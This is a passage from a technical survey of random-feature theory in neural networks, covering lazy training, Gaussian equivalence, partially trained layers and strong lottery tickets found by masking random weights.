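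Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended this to deep networks. They considered all the ways to set each layer's multiplier, starting scale and learning rate as powers of the width, excluding those that make the activations or outputs diverge and those for which training never changes the network's function. Every remaining scaling either learns features in the infinite-width limit or reduces to a fixed kernel, but not both. The proof covers tanh and a smoothed ReLU, and training runs whose length doesn't grow with the width. The default scaling in common software gives a fixed kernel, because its learning rate must shrink as 1/width to keep the outputs finite. Yang and Hu proposed an alternative, the maximal update parametrisation, in which every layer changes as much as it can without making the activations or outputs diverge. *A Spectral Condition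 for Feature Learning* (2023) extends the theory to convolutional networks, transformers and optimisers such as Adam.

In every infinite-width limit that allows feature learning, the raw output before training is zero for all inputs, because random positive and negative contributions cancel when the factor multiplying them is small. The initial output therefore contains no information.

At finite width, networks lie on a continuum between the two regimes. According to *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026), recent work locates a network on this continuum by the absolute scale of its starting weights and their relative scale across layers. For a two-layer model, *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) derives a threshold for leaving the lazy regime, which rises with the starting scale of both layers. Feature learning in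 this model generally requires the first layer's weights to start much smaller than the second's.

Label noise can also end lazy training. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) calls a network of width m lazy as long as no unit's weights have moved by more than 1/√m. If training adds fresh random noise to the labels at each step, then with high probability every unit's weights move farther than this, in a time inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. The proof is for networks without nonlinear activations.

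### What fixed features cost a trained network

Chizat and colleagues tested lazy training on CIFAR-10 by multiplying the output of two standard image networks by ten million. Test accuracy fell from 89.7 to 61.7 percent for a widened VGG-11 and from 91.0 to 56.7 percent for a widened ResNet. They quote 84.2 percent for a method based on random features, so a lazy network can be worse than a good set of random features with a readout. Part of the drop comes from optimisation. The lazy networks had more than enough weights to fit the training data but reached only 61.0 and 55.0 percent accuracy on it, because some combinations of the gradient features were so weak that gradient descent barely used them. Chizat and colleagues mention a linearised network with a specially designed architecture that avoids this problem and reaches 77.4 percent, which is still more than ten points below the ordinary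 networks.

These results are consistent with the close agreement that Lee and colleagues found, because a network can track its linearised version closely under a scaling that favours lazy training and perform better under one that doesn't. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) shows that the same finite network can train lazily or not, depending on its output scale, and notes that the two limits lead to qualitatively different solutions in transformers.

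van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, offer a formula for what changes inside the network. They modelled how the hidden representations of two training examples move relative to each other. With small starting weights, the squared distance between the two representations after training is proportional to ‖x₁ − x₂‖·‖y₁ − y₂‖, the distance between the inputs times the distance between their targets. Two inputs with the same target end up in the same place. With large starting weights, the targets drop out of the formula, and the final distance depends on the inputs and the random start. The model ignores the architecture, apart from effective learning rates fitted to each network, but it matched deep networks on small artificial datasets.

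The difference shows up on inputs the network has never seen. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) describes networks trained on a continuous version of XOR with one region of inputs held out. Those with small starting weights learned to ignore irrelevant variation and gave correct answers in the held-out region. The lazy networks kept random, nearly orthogonal projections of the inputs and failed there.

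Fixed features also rule out transfer. Yang and Hu proved that in the kernel regime, training on one task leaves the hidden features no more useful for another task than random ones. They computed word embeddings for American cities and states. These were scattered at random in the kernel limit, but in the feature-learning limit the cities separated from the states.

Feature learning compresses the representation into fewer dimensions, and *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) argues that this can eventually leave a network with frozen and duplicate units that prevent it from adapting to new data. Lazy networks have the advantage of avoiding this because their weights stay near their random initial values.

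### Nearly linear in the input

Let the input x consist of d independent standard normal numbers and let a hidden unit have a weight vector w of length 1. Then z = w·x is also standard normal. Gaussian equivalence says that, for the purpose of fitting a readout, we can replace the feature σ(z) by

μ₀ + μ₁z + μ₂ε,

where ε is fresh normal noise that has nothing to do with the input. The coefficients are the mean of σ(z), the mean of zσ(z), and whatever is needed to give the replacement the same variance as the original. For ReLU:

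- μ₀ is the mean of max(z, 0), which is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399
- μ₁ is the mean of z² counted only where z is positive, which is half of 1, or 0.5
- the mean square of the feature is also 0.5, so μ₂ = √(0.5 − 0.159 − 0.25) ≈ 0.301.

About 73 percent of the feature's variance is therefore linear in the input. The remainder isn't really noise, because x determines it completely. It acts like noise because it is almost unrelated from one input to the next. Expanding the ReLU angle map for two inputs whose cosine is c gives

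cos(new) = 1/π + c/2 + c²/(2π) + …

The first two terms come from the constant and linear parts. Independent inputs are nearly orthogonal, with c around 1/√d, so the third term is about 1/(2πd), and what a readout learns about the nonlinear part from one example hardly carries over to another. For an input compared with itself, c is 1, and the nonlinear terms add up to 1 − 1/π − 1/2 = 0.18, which is μ₂² divided by the mean square, 0.5.

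Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, proved that the replacement leaves the training and test errors unchanged in the limit where the input dimension, the number of units and the number of examples grow in fixed proportion. They assumed Gaussian inputs and weights, a smooth convex loss with a ridge-like penalty, and labels that depend on a single direction in the input space. They also assumed that the activation function satisfies σ(−z) = −σ(z), which is true of tanh but not ReLU. But the two models had nearly the same errors in a simulation with ReLU, 200-dimensional inputs and 600 examples.

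At this scale, a readout on random features can learn only a linear function of the inputs, just like a readout on the raw inputs, because the features amount to constants, linear functions and noise. The noise acts like an additional ridge penalty. For example, the target x₁x₂, a relative of XOR, is positive when the first two inputs have the same sign. It is uncorrelated with every linear function of the inputs, so a readout does no better than always answering zero. The three-unit network in the first section could compute XOR because it had only two inputs.

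Photographs don't satisfy these assumptions. On CIFAR-10, 3,072 random features beat the 3,072 raw pixel values even when the network was fully connected, which would be impossible if the assumptions held. The features probably won because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so most of the variation between images lies in far fewer than 3,072 directions, and the network's width is large compared with that smaller number.

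### Wider layers reach higher degrees

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, worked out what happens when the width grows faster than the dimension. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere and unlimited training data, a readout on m random features fits

- the linear part of the target if m is between d and d²
- the part of degree up to 2 if m is between d² and d³
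- in general, the part of degree up to k if m is between dᵏ and dᵏ⁺¹.

(The results hold in the limit of large d, with m well inside each range.) The reason is roughly that the number of terms grows quickly with degree. In 100 dimensions there are 100 linear terms, 5,050 quadratic ones and 171,700 cubic ones, and a random layer has to cover them all because its weights aren't fitted to the ones that matter. Gradient features reach one degree higher at the same width because each is a switch multiplied by an input coordinate.

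In simulations with up to 100 inputs, random features did no better than a constant on a quadratic target, the sum of the squares of half the coordinates minus the sum of the squares of the other half. Gradient features could fit this target but failed on a cubic one. Networks whose number of units grows only in proportion to the number of inputs can approximate both targets well, but their hidden weights have to suit the target.

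Ghorbani and colleagues used ReLU units with a shifted threshold because a readout on ReLU units without biases cannot fit some functions, such as x₁x₂x₃, however many units there are. ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2, a linear function plus one that is the same for z and −z. Any weighted sum of these units is therefore a linear function of x plus one that is the same for x and −x. The product x₁x₂x₃ changes sign when x does and is not linear, so it cannot be written this way.

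Limited data imposes the same limit as limited width. With fewer than about dᵏ⁺¹ examples, no kernel method whose kernel is unaffected by rotations of the input can learn more than the degree-k part of the target function, even at infinite width. With the usual Gaussian initialization, the tangent kernel of a wide fully connected network is unaffected by rotations at any depth, so making a lazy network deeper doesn't get it past this limit.

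The Gaussian replacement becomes less reliable at larger sizes. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies layers in which the numbers of units and examples both grow like d². If the target depends on only a few directions in the input space, the fitted readout picks up squares of the input along those directions. Squares of normally distributed numbers have a skewed distribution, which a Gaussian model with the same mean and variance doesn't capture. The predicted errors are still right if training and testing both use squared error, but wrong if either uses another measure, such as the share of misclassified examples. The paper corrects the theory by treating those few directions exactly and replacing only the rest with Gaussian noise.

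### Predicting a random network from its weights

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, uses the regularity of random networks to estimate a network's average output without running it on any input. The usual method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the outputs. With N samples, the squared error is proportional to 1/N, and the sample may miss rare events.

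For a single hidden layer of ReLU units and standard normal inputs, the average output of a particular network can be calculated exactly. The sum entering unit j is Gaussian with standard deviation ‖wⱼ‖, so the unit's average activation is 0.399‖wⱼ‖, with the same constant as μ₀. Multiplying these averages by the output weights and adding the results gives the network's average output. In deeper networks, the sums entering the later layers are only approximately Gaussian, and they are correlated. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracks the cumulants of the activations. The first cumulants are the means, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a Gaussian. The algorithm starts from the known cumulants of the input, carries them through each weight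 matrix exactly and through each activation function with a truncated series, and returns the mean of the output.

The truncation works because different units in a wide random layer are only weakly correlated, by about 1/√m at width m, so higher powers of the correlation become negligible. A unit's variance doesn't shrink with width, so the algorithm has to separately handle terms that involve the same unit more than once. When Wu and colleagues left out this correction, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider. With the correction, tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error proportional to 1/mᴷ at a fixed depth.

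The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proves that for small enough error targets and polynomial activation functions, its method needs fewer operations than sampling by a factor of m. In ReLU networks of width 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the paper acknowledges that its unoptimised code often takes longer to run than sampling. The method does best on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it came within 30 percent of the true probability for events 100 times rarer than one in 5,695. That many samples would usually miss such an event altogether.

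Trained networks are harder for this method to estimate because training makes particular departures from randomness important. The method starts from a Gaussian approximation and corrects the lowest-order deviations, but a trained network may depend on a few specific high-order deviations, and there are far too many of those to track them all. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the small network was no longer random once training began. The Alignment Research Center suspects that an estimator for trained networks will need extra information about which deviations matter, updated at every training step.

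## Theory: what fixed random features cannot represent cheaply, and how little training repairs it

With no limit on width, a readout on random ReLU units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like, provided the random draw can produce every direction and every bias. By the universal approximation theorem, for any given error, some finite set of units with suitable weights approximates the function to within that error. A small change in a unit's weights changes its output only slightly on a bounded region, so a random unit with nearly the same weights can replace each unit in the set. Enough draws will eventually produce all the replacements.

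Drawing random units until one aligns well with a given direction can take a very long time. In ten dimensions, about one random direction in 134 lies within 45 degrees of a given direction. In 100 dimensions, about one in 14 quadrillion does. But a readout doesn't need a well-aligned unit, because it can combine many badly aligned ones, although how well that works depends on the target.

### A single neuron as the target

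Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, start with a linear target, w\*·x, where w\* has length 1 and the d-dimensional input x is standard normal. Suppose each feature is also linear, the product of x with a random weight vector. With r features, the readout can only build directions inside the r-dimensional subspace that the weight vectors span. On average, this subspace contains a share r/d of the squared length of w\*, so the expected squared error is 1 − r/d. Reaching zero error therefore takes d random features, none of which is likely to point near w\*, whereas a single feature aligned with w\* would be enough.

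A bend is harder to assemble from misaligned parts. Let the target be one ReLU neuron, ReLU(w\*·x + b\*), with w\* of length d³. Yehudai and Shamir prove that for a suitable bias b\*, and for any direction of w\*, a readout almost certainly can't bring the squared error down to 1/50 unless

r · max|uᵢ| ≥ exp(cd)/(200d⁴),

where the u's are the readout coefficients and c is a positive constant that doesn't depend on d. Either the number of features or the largest coefficient has to grow exponentially with the dimension. Large coefficients are a poor way out, because huge terms would have to cancel almost exactly, and ridge regression penalises them. Extra depth doesn't help either, since the theorem covers any network whose first layer multiplies the input by a random matrix, as long as the features themselves aren't exponentially large. A second theorem covers features of any kind that don't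 depend on the target, including kernels and the gradient features of lazy training, but it only shows that some direction w\* is hard.

The proof uses a zigzag wave that varies along one direction and is flat in all others. Two such waves in different random directions are almost uncorrelated, and in high dimensions there are exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions. A fixed function can't correlate noticeably with more than a few of these waves, for the same reason that a vector of length 1 can't have a large component along every axis. If we fix the random features first and then pick the wave's direction at random, every feature is almost certainly nearly useless for approximating the wave. The wave is a sum of 6d² + 1 ReLU neurons, all with weights along that direction, plus a constant. If the readout could approximate each of those neurons well, it could also approximate the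 wave, so there must be at least one neuron it can't approximate well.

The theorem concerns approximation to very high precision. Dividing the target by d³ turns it into an ordinary neuron with a weight vector of length 1, and the permitted squared error becomes 1/(50d⁶), or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ in 100 dimensions. The degree limits found by Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that at ordinary precision the number of random features needed is a power of d. For a neuron without a bias, the constant, linear and quadratic parts together leave out 2.3 percent of the mean square, and adding the part of degree four reduces this to 0.9 percent. In 100 dimensions, a readout needs more than 10,000 random features to reach 2.3 percent and more than 100 million to reach 0.9 percent. Yehudai and Shamir's conclusion that random features cannot learn "even a single ReLU neuron" is therefore too strong for rough approximations,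 but random features are still extremely inefficient, since one trained unit needs only 100 weights and a bias. Yehudai and Shamir also point out that standard gradient methods learn single neurons easily.

The exponential bound does not apply to polynomials of low degree. Yehudai and Shamir show that for a fixed degree, the required width grows only as a power of the input dimension. Their estimate of this width is too large to be useful in practice, exceeding 10¹⁰⁰ units for quadratic polynomials in ten inputs.

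The averages over random units that Rahimi and Recht considered, with no coefficient larger than C, are also easy targets. Yehudai and Shamir's bound implies that, with ReLU units and inputs of length at most 1, 99 percent of draws of r units allow a readout whose error is at most about 7C/√r on every input. For C = 1, about 5,000 units are enough for an error below 0.1, whatever the input dimension. But if the target depends on a small region of weights that the draw hits with probability p, C has to be about 1/p or more, so C measures how poorly the random distribution covers the units that the target depends on.

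### Training a few of the units

If poor coverage is the problem, a few trained units might supply what the random ones lack. He, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks*, analysed networks in which training fits the whole readout and the incoming weights and biases of a proportion P of the hidden units. The other hidden units keep their random weights. P = 0 gives a readout on random features, and P = 1 gives a fully trained network.

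They first define a mismatch κ for each way of drawing units. Some units matter more than others because no combination of other units can stand in for them, and an ideal distribution would draw these more often. The mismatch is the largest ratio between the ideal density and the actual one. A perfect match gives κ = 1, while κ = 50 means that the draw produces some useful units fifty times too rarely. If the fixed units have mismatch κ₀ and the trainable ones κ₁, the mismatch of the whole layer is at most

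κ_P = 1 / (P/κ₁ + (1 − P)/κ₀),

and with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared error of the best readout is at most a constant times (κ_P · log(m/δ)/m)^α for a layer of m units. In effect, a fixed unit counts as 1/κ₀ of an ideal unit and a trainable one as 1/κ₁.

The theorem applies to one hidden layer. It assumes that the features have a finite mean square and that κ₀ and κ₁ keep bounding the mismatches as the required precision increases. It also assumes that the kernel's eigenvalues, which measure how strongly it represents successively finer patterns, fall off as k^−α with α above 1, and that the targets belong to the function space of a reference kernel. The proof draws the "trainable" units from the ideal distribution for the whole class of targets instead of training them, so the bound doesn't establish whether gradient descent would find units that good.

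He and colleagues work out the constants for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, with ReLU units whose biases they multiply by a scale τ before normalising each unit's weights. In five dimensions with τ = 1, about 92 percent of random units bend somewhere on the sphere. With τ = 10, only 17 percent do, and the rest are linear or zero for every input, so the readout gets little from them. For this second case the formula uses κ₀ = 67.9, κ₁ = 1 and α = 7/4. With 1,000 hidden units it gives:

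| Trainable units | Equivalent number of ideal units | Error bound (all fixed = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 1 |
| 41 | 55.1 | 0.099 |
| 200 | 212 | 0.0094 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0006 |

Making about 4.1 percent of the units trainable achieves 90 percent of the improvement in the bound, but the remaining bound is still about 160 times the one for a fully trainable layer. The percentage also depends on a loose estimate of the mismatch. He and colleagues prove that for high precision the true mismatch lies between about 17 and 34, then use twice the upper value to be safe. Using 34 in the same formula raises the required proportion to 8 percent, and using 17 raises it to 16 percent. With a well-matched draw (τ = 1), training has less to repair, and the formula gives 38 percent.

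The bound is an upper limit on the error for the worst target in the class, and actual errors can behave differently. In a test with five-dimensional inputs, He and colleagues trained layers of 64 units on a single target, using 12,000 examples and 21 random starts. As the theory predicts, the proportion needed for 90 percent of the improvement fell overall as τ rose, but the predicted and measured curves matched only in their general shape.

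They also trained deeper networks on simple functions of one or two variables. With four hidden layers of 64 units and GELU activations (a smooth relative of ReLU), training two units per layer reduced the loss on a two-dimensional surface from 0.172 to 0.0016. That is 99 percent of the reduction achieved by full training, but the remaining loss was still 375 times higher. On a sum of five waves of different frequencies, training two units per layer achieved 74 percent of the reduction with GELU and 49 percent with tanh. All these figures are based on training losses and don't measure accuracy on new inputs.

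The fixed units do contribute. In networks with five hidden layers and 32 trained units in each, adding 224 fixed units per layer cut the training loss by 94 percent. Some of that gain may come from the trained units, which have more incoming weights in a wider network.

In deep networks, trained early units can also make later random units useful by giving them the right input. He et al. constructed a network for the target (x₂² − 1/3) + ½(x₃² − 1/3) in which each of 20 random first-layer units receives one coordinate, almost always x₁, which doesn't affect the target. In 99.6 percent of draws, no unit receives x₂ or x₃, and the network can't do better than always outputting zero, which gives a squared error of 1/9. Four trained first-layer units are enough to compute |x₂| and |x₃|. Two blocks of 20 fixed second-layer units with random thresholds then turn these into approximate parabolas,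 and the expected error falls below 0.00003.

### Keeping the weights random but learning their distribution

Another approach spreads the training over all units instead of concentrating it in a few. In *Half-Layered Neural Networks*, Alpaydın (2025) gives each hidden unit a fixed random weight vector r and two trained numbers, u and u₀. The unit multiplies r·x by u, adds u₀ and applies the activation function. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the results per trained weight were close to those of ordinary networks:

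| Network | Trained weights | Test accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on pixels | 7,850 | 92.3% |
| 256 half units | 3,082 | 92.6% |
| 16 fully trained units | 12,730 | 94.4% |
| 1,024 half units | 12,298 | 95.2% |
| 32 fully trained units | 25,450 | 96.0% |
| 2,048 half units | 24,586 | 95.6% |

Matching 32 trained units to within half a point took 64 times as many half units, so using half units reduces the number of trained weights but not the computation. On FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images, 2,048 half units reached 85.7 percent and 32 trained units reached 86.6 percent.

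Half units did worse behind trained convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. A linear readout directly on these layers reached 98.9 percent on MNIST and 90.3 percent on FashionMNIST. When Alpaydın inserted a layer of half units before the readout, the best results were 97.1 and 86.2 percent. He attributes the drop to too much smoothing by the random units. Another likely reason is that u and u₀ can shift, stretch or flip a unit's response but can't point its weight vector in a more useful direction.

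Alpaydın (2026), in *HalfNet*, removes this restriction by training the distribution from which the directions come. For hidden unit h, the weight vector is

r_h = Bz_h + σ ⊙ ε_h,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The vectors z_h and ε_h contain standard normal numbers that never change after the first draw. Training adjusts the matrix B, which has one row for each of the d inputs and only k columns, and the vector σ, which has one entry per input. All units in the layer share B and σ. The random weights therefore keep a normal distribution, but with a learned covariance, BBᵀ plus a diagonal matrix of the squared σ's.

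Without the σ term, each unit computes z_h·(Bᵀx), which is a trained linear projection of the input onto k numbers, followed by ordinary random features of those numbers. A few dozen random directions cover a space of 8 or 16 dimensions far better than one of 784. With 64 hidden units on MNIST, HalfNet reached 94.3 percent accuracy at k = 8 and 95.3 percent at k = 16, while a fully trained layer of the same width reached 97.1 percent. At k = 16, HalfNet has about 14,100 trained weights, compared with 50,900 in the fully trained network.

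The result on CIFAR-10 was stronger. In a network with one trained convolutional layer and a hidden layer of 256 units with 8,192 inputs, k = 32 matched full training with about an eighth of the weights. Accuracy dropped when Alpaydın gave the convolutional filters the same form with k = 8. Those filters are small and have few weights to save. He tested only images, whose neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and expects smaller benefits on data with weaker correlations.

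Alpaydın imposes this structure, but ordinary training can also produce something close to it. In *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) trained 50 copies of a network with seven hidden layers on CIFAR-10, each from a different random start. They estimated the covariance of the weights in every layer, then drew new weights from normal distributions with those covariances. When the layers were wide enough, networks with the new weights classified about as accurately as the trained ones. Training changed the covariances a great deal but left the purely random part of the weights near its starting values.

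Drawing each layer independently would not have worked. Two wide layers with different weights from the same distribution have nearly the same kernel, so their features are approximately rotated copies of each other, and a second layer suited to one copy would not suit the other. The "rainbow" model of Guth and colleagues therefore rotates each layer's weight covariance to match the previous layer's features.

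The learned covariances were concentrated in few directions. In a smaller network of width 128, Guth and colleagues could project one layer's weights onto about 30 directions without losing accuracy. However, these networks are atypical because they use fixed wavelet filters for the spatial part of the computation and learn only how to combine the filters' outputs. The normal approximation got worse in narrow networks and on harder datasets, and Guth and colleagues consider it too strong an assumption for complex tasks at practical widths. The resampled networks are also not untrained in any useful sense, because all their information about the task comes from covariances that training produced.

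### What one gradient step changes

Theory can describe in detail how training begins to turn the weights toward a useful direction. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) studied a one-hidden-layer network with Gaussian inputs and a target that depends on a single direction β. They took one gradient step on the hidden weights while holding the readout at its random values, then fit a ridge readout to the new features using fresh examples. The input dimension, the width and the number of examples all grow in proportion, the regime in which a readout on random features can learn only a linear function.

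With their scaling, the initial output is close to zero, so the error the network has to correct is essentially the label y. The gradient for hidden unit i is then approximately

μ₁ · aᵢ · (average of y·x over the examples),

up to a common factor, where aᵢ is the unit's readout weight and μ₁ is the average slope of the activation function. The average in brackets is the same for every unit. One step therefore moves all the weight vectors along a single line, some forward and some backward, and with enough examples this line points close to β.

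The effect depends on the size of the step. If the step moves each weight vector by only about 1/√m of its length, where m is the width, the features improve, but the readout still can't beat the best linear function of the inputs, even after any fixed number of such steps. If the step moves the weights by about their original length, the units are no longer nearly orthogonal to β. Ba and colleagues prove that for some targets, the readout then does better than any ridge regression on the initial random features, on the gradient features, or with a wide range of rotation-invariant kernels. Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, derived the exact test error for random weights with an added component of this kind. They also find that the network becomes able to learn nonlinear functions along the direction of the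 gradient.

A single gradient step can find only the direction given by the average of y·x. The target x₁x₂ has no linear part, so this average is zero apart from sampling noise, and the first step has no direction to align with. Ba and colleagues exclude such targets by assumption. *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) cites a proof that when a target depends on several directions and the number of examples is proportional to the dimension, gradient updates of the first layer can learn only one of those directions.

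### The condition for cheap random features

Unless the target is nearly linear, fixed random weights are efficient only if they point in the directions the task depends on often enough that a layer of practical width contains many suitable units. Gaussian weights in a fully connected layer spread evenly over all directions, so they meet this condition when the inputs have few dimensions or vary mainly along a few. They fall far short when the target bends sharply along one direction among hundreds.

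Better coverage doesn't always require labels. Guth and colleagues compared the directions that training emphasised in each layer with the principal components of the layer's inputs, the directions along which those inputs vary most. In the early layers, projecting the learned weights onto the principal components preserved them almost as well as the best projection of the same size. In deeper layers the match was worse, and the labels mattered more.

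## Theory and tests: subnetworks of random weights that reproduce a trained network

We can also leave every weight at its random value and only delete connections, using a list of zeros and ones, called a mask, to record which ones to keep. If the random network is large enough, some set of deletions leaves a network that computes nearly the same outputs as a given smaller trained one. Researchers call this remaining network a strong lottery ticket. The name comes from Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large random network contains a small subnetwork that can be trained to match the accuracy of the full network after training. A strong ticket is accurate with its original random weights.

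### One weight from twenty random numbers

If a trained network has a weight of 0.3 and we have twenty random numbers between −1 and 1, the closest number typically differs from 0.3 by about 0.05. We can get closer by adding some of the numbers together. Twenty numbers have 2²⁰ subsets, or about a million, and most of the subset sums lie within a few units of zero. Near 0.3 there are typically about 200,000 sums per unit, so the closest sum is within a few millionths of the weight. Each extra random number doubles the number of sums and roughly halves the error. The number of random values needed to get within ε of the weight is therefore proportional to log(1/ε). It would be proportional to 1/ε if we could use only one of them.

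Even with this count, the sums could bunch together and leave gaps. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) relies on a theorem by George Lueker to rule this out with high probability. For some constant C, drawing C·log(2/min(ε, δ)) numbers uniformly between −1 and 1 is enough to ensure that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every target between −0.5 and 0.5 is within ε of the sum of some subset.

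### From one weight to a network

A connection has only one weight, so the random network needs an intermediate layer to add up the contributions of several weights. If a unit in this layer receives x through a random weight a and sends its output through a random weight b, it contributes b·ReLU(ax). When a is positive, this equals abx for positive x and zero for negative x. From the units with positive a, we keep a subset whose products ab add up to about w, so their total contribution is close to wx for every positive x. A second subset, chosen the same way from the units with negative a, approximates wx for negative x.

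For a layer with d inputs and d outputs, each input gets its own group of intermediate units, and the mask cuts their connections to all other inputs. The output units can share these groups, because each has its own connections to them and can select its own subset. To build a deep network, we stack such pairs of layers. Pensia and colleagues assume that no layer of the target lengthens its input, so errors add up from layer to layer but don't multiply. For a target of width d and depth l, the random network then has to be twice as deep, with a width proportional to

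d · log(dl / min(ε, δ)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, this one random network contains an approximation to every target of that size, accurate to within ε on all inputs of length at most 1.

The first proof, in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020), needed far more units because it relied on finding single intermediate units whose random weights happened to be close to the required values. For a two-layer target of width 100, an error of 0.1 and a 1 percent chance of failure, its bound is about 4 quadrillion units per added layer. The logarithmic bound is about 1,450 times C, a constant the theorem does not specify.

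Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, independently found another logarithmic construction. They build each weight from pieces of decreasing size, much as binary notation builds a number from halves, quarters and eighths. Uniform draws seldom produce the smallest pieces, so they draw the weights from a distribution with density proportional to 1/|w|. Their layers are wider than those of Pensia and colleagues by a factor of about d, but their construction doesn't require the assumption that layers don't lengthen their inputs. Without that assumption, a ten-layer ReLU network with 100 units per layer requires each weight to be accurate to about 4 × 10⁻²⁶ in the worst case. Random draws would almost never produce a single unit that accurate, but halving the error 85 times is enough.

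Pensia and colleagues also proved, by counting masks, that no construction can improve much on the logarithm. A network with P connections has 2ᴾ masks, so a mask carries at most P bits. Specifying the weights of a d × d target matrix directly to precision ε takes about d²·log₂(1/ε) bits, so P must be at least of that order.

Later proofs cover other architectures and kinds of weights. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) lists extensions to convolutional networks, with the same logarithmic overhead, and to networks that respect a symmetry of their inputs. *Finding Everything within Random Binary Networks* (2021) shows that the random weights can all be +1 or −1 if the network is wider and deeper by a factor that is a power of the logarithm. The basic subset-sum argument doesn't control how many connections remain. *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Natale,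 Ferré and Giambartolomei, 2024) controls this number by using only subsets of a fixed size.

### Deleting connections or deleting units

Deleting whole hidden units is much less powerful. Malach and colleagues proved that in a network with one hidden layer, it is only as powerful as training a readout on random features, up to a polynomial difference in width. Yehudai and Shamir's lower bound therefore applies, so no selection of random units of practical size can reproduce a single ReLU neuron to high precision in high dimensions.

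Deleting single connections avoids this limit because it changes the direction of a unit's weight vector, so the right directions don't have to be present in the random draw. In 100 dimensions, for example, a random vector almost never points along a given axis, but deleting all but one of a unit's incoming connections makes its weight vector point exactly along an axis.

### Searching for a mask

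The proofs start from a trained target network. Pensia and colleagues applied the construction to a network with 500 hidden units that classified 97.19 percent of MNIST test digits correctly. For each of its 397,000 weights, they drew about 21 random values and used an optimisation program to find the subset whose sum was closest to the weight. The accuracy stayed at 97.19 percent, but the search took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores, and the sums used 3.7 million random values to replace the original weights.

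Without a trained network to match, one has to search for a mask that does well on the task. Malach and colleagues point out that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can be guaranteed to find the best mask, because such an algorithm would also find the best two-layer network for any data. Ordinary training has the same worst-case limit and often works anyway, so whether mask search works has to be tested by experiment.

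In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou, Lan and colleagues trained a network, reset it to its starting weights, and kept only the connections whose weights had ended up large without changing sign. The resulting network classified up to 80 percent of MNIST digits and 24 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, where guessing gives 10 percent. When they also gave all the remaining weights in a layer the same magnitude, keeping their signs, accuracy rose to as much as 86 percent on MNIST and 41 percent on CIFAR-10. They then trained the mask, the choice of which connections to keep, directly by learning a probability of keeping each one.

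Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, replaced the probabilities with scores. Their algorithm, edge-popup, uses only the highest-scoring connections in each layer, for example the top 30 percent. After each batch of examples, it raises each connection's score if the signal through it would push the receiving unit in the direction that reduces the error, and lowers the score if the signal would push the other way. It also updates the scores of deleted connections, so those connections can return.

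On ImageNet, they compared subnetworks of a random Wide ResNet-50 with trained networks:

| Network | Weights in use | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork, bell-curve weights | 20.6 million | 68.0% |
| Subnetwork, weights of equal size and random sign | 20.6 million | 73.3% |
| Trained ResNet-34 | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
| Trained ResNet-50 | 25 million | 76.1% |
| Trained Wide ResNet-50 | 69 million | 78.1% |

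The best subnetwork does far better than the linear readouts on random ResNet-18 features, which reached 12.2 percent. It matches a trained network of about its own size, but a trained ResNet-50, which is only slightly larger, does almost three points better. The full Wide ResNet-50, when trained, does almost five points better than the subnetwork.

In *Slot Machines*, Aladago and Torresani (2021) kept all the connections and gave each one several possible random values. Scores again determine which value each connection uses. With one value per connection, there is nothing to choose, and accuracy is at chance level. With eight, a six-layer network did better on CIFAR-10 than the same network with trained weights. The deeper VGG-19 reached 91.7 percent, compared with 92.6 percent after ordinary training. The search took about as much computation as training and needed extra memory for the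 scores.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, applied edge-popup to language. They repeated a single random layer, with a different mask at each depth. On two tasks, recognising duplicate questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another, the masked network reached 79 and 91 percent of the accuracy of RoBERTa-base, a trained language model. These ratios are less impressive than they sound, because the first task has only two possible answers, and random guessing already reaches more than half of any trained model's accuracy. The network also took its input word vectors (embeddings) from a trained RoBERTa, and trained embeddings can make even an unmasked random transformer useful on simple tasks.

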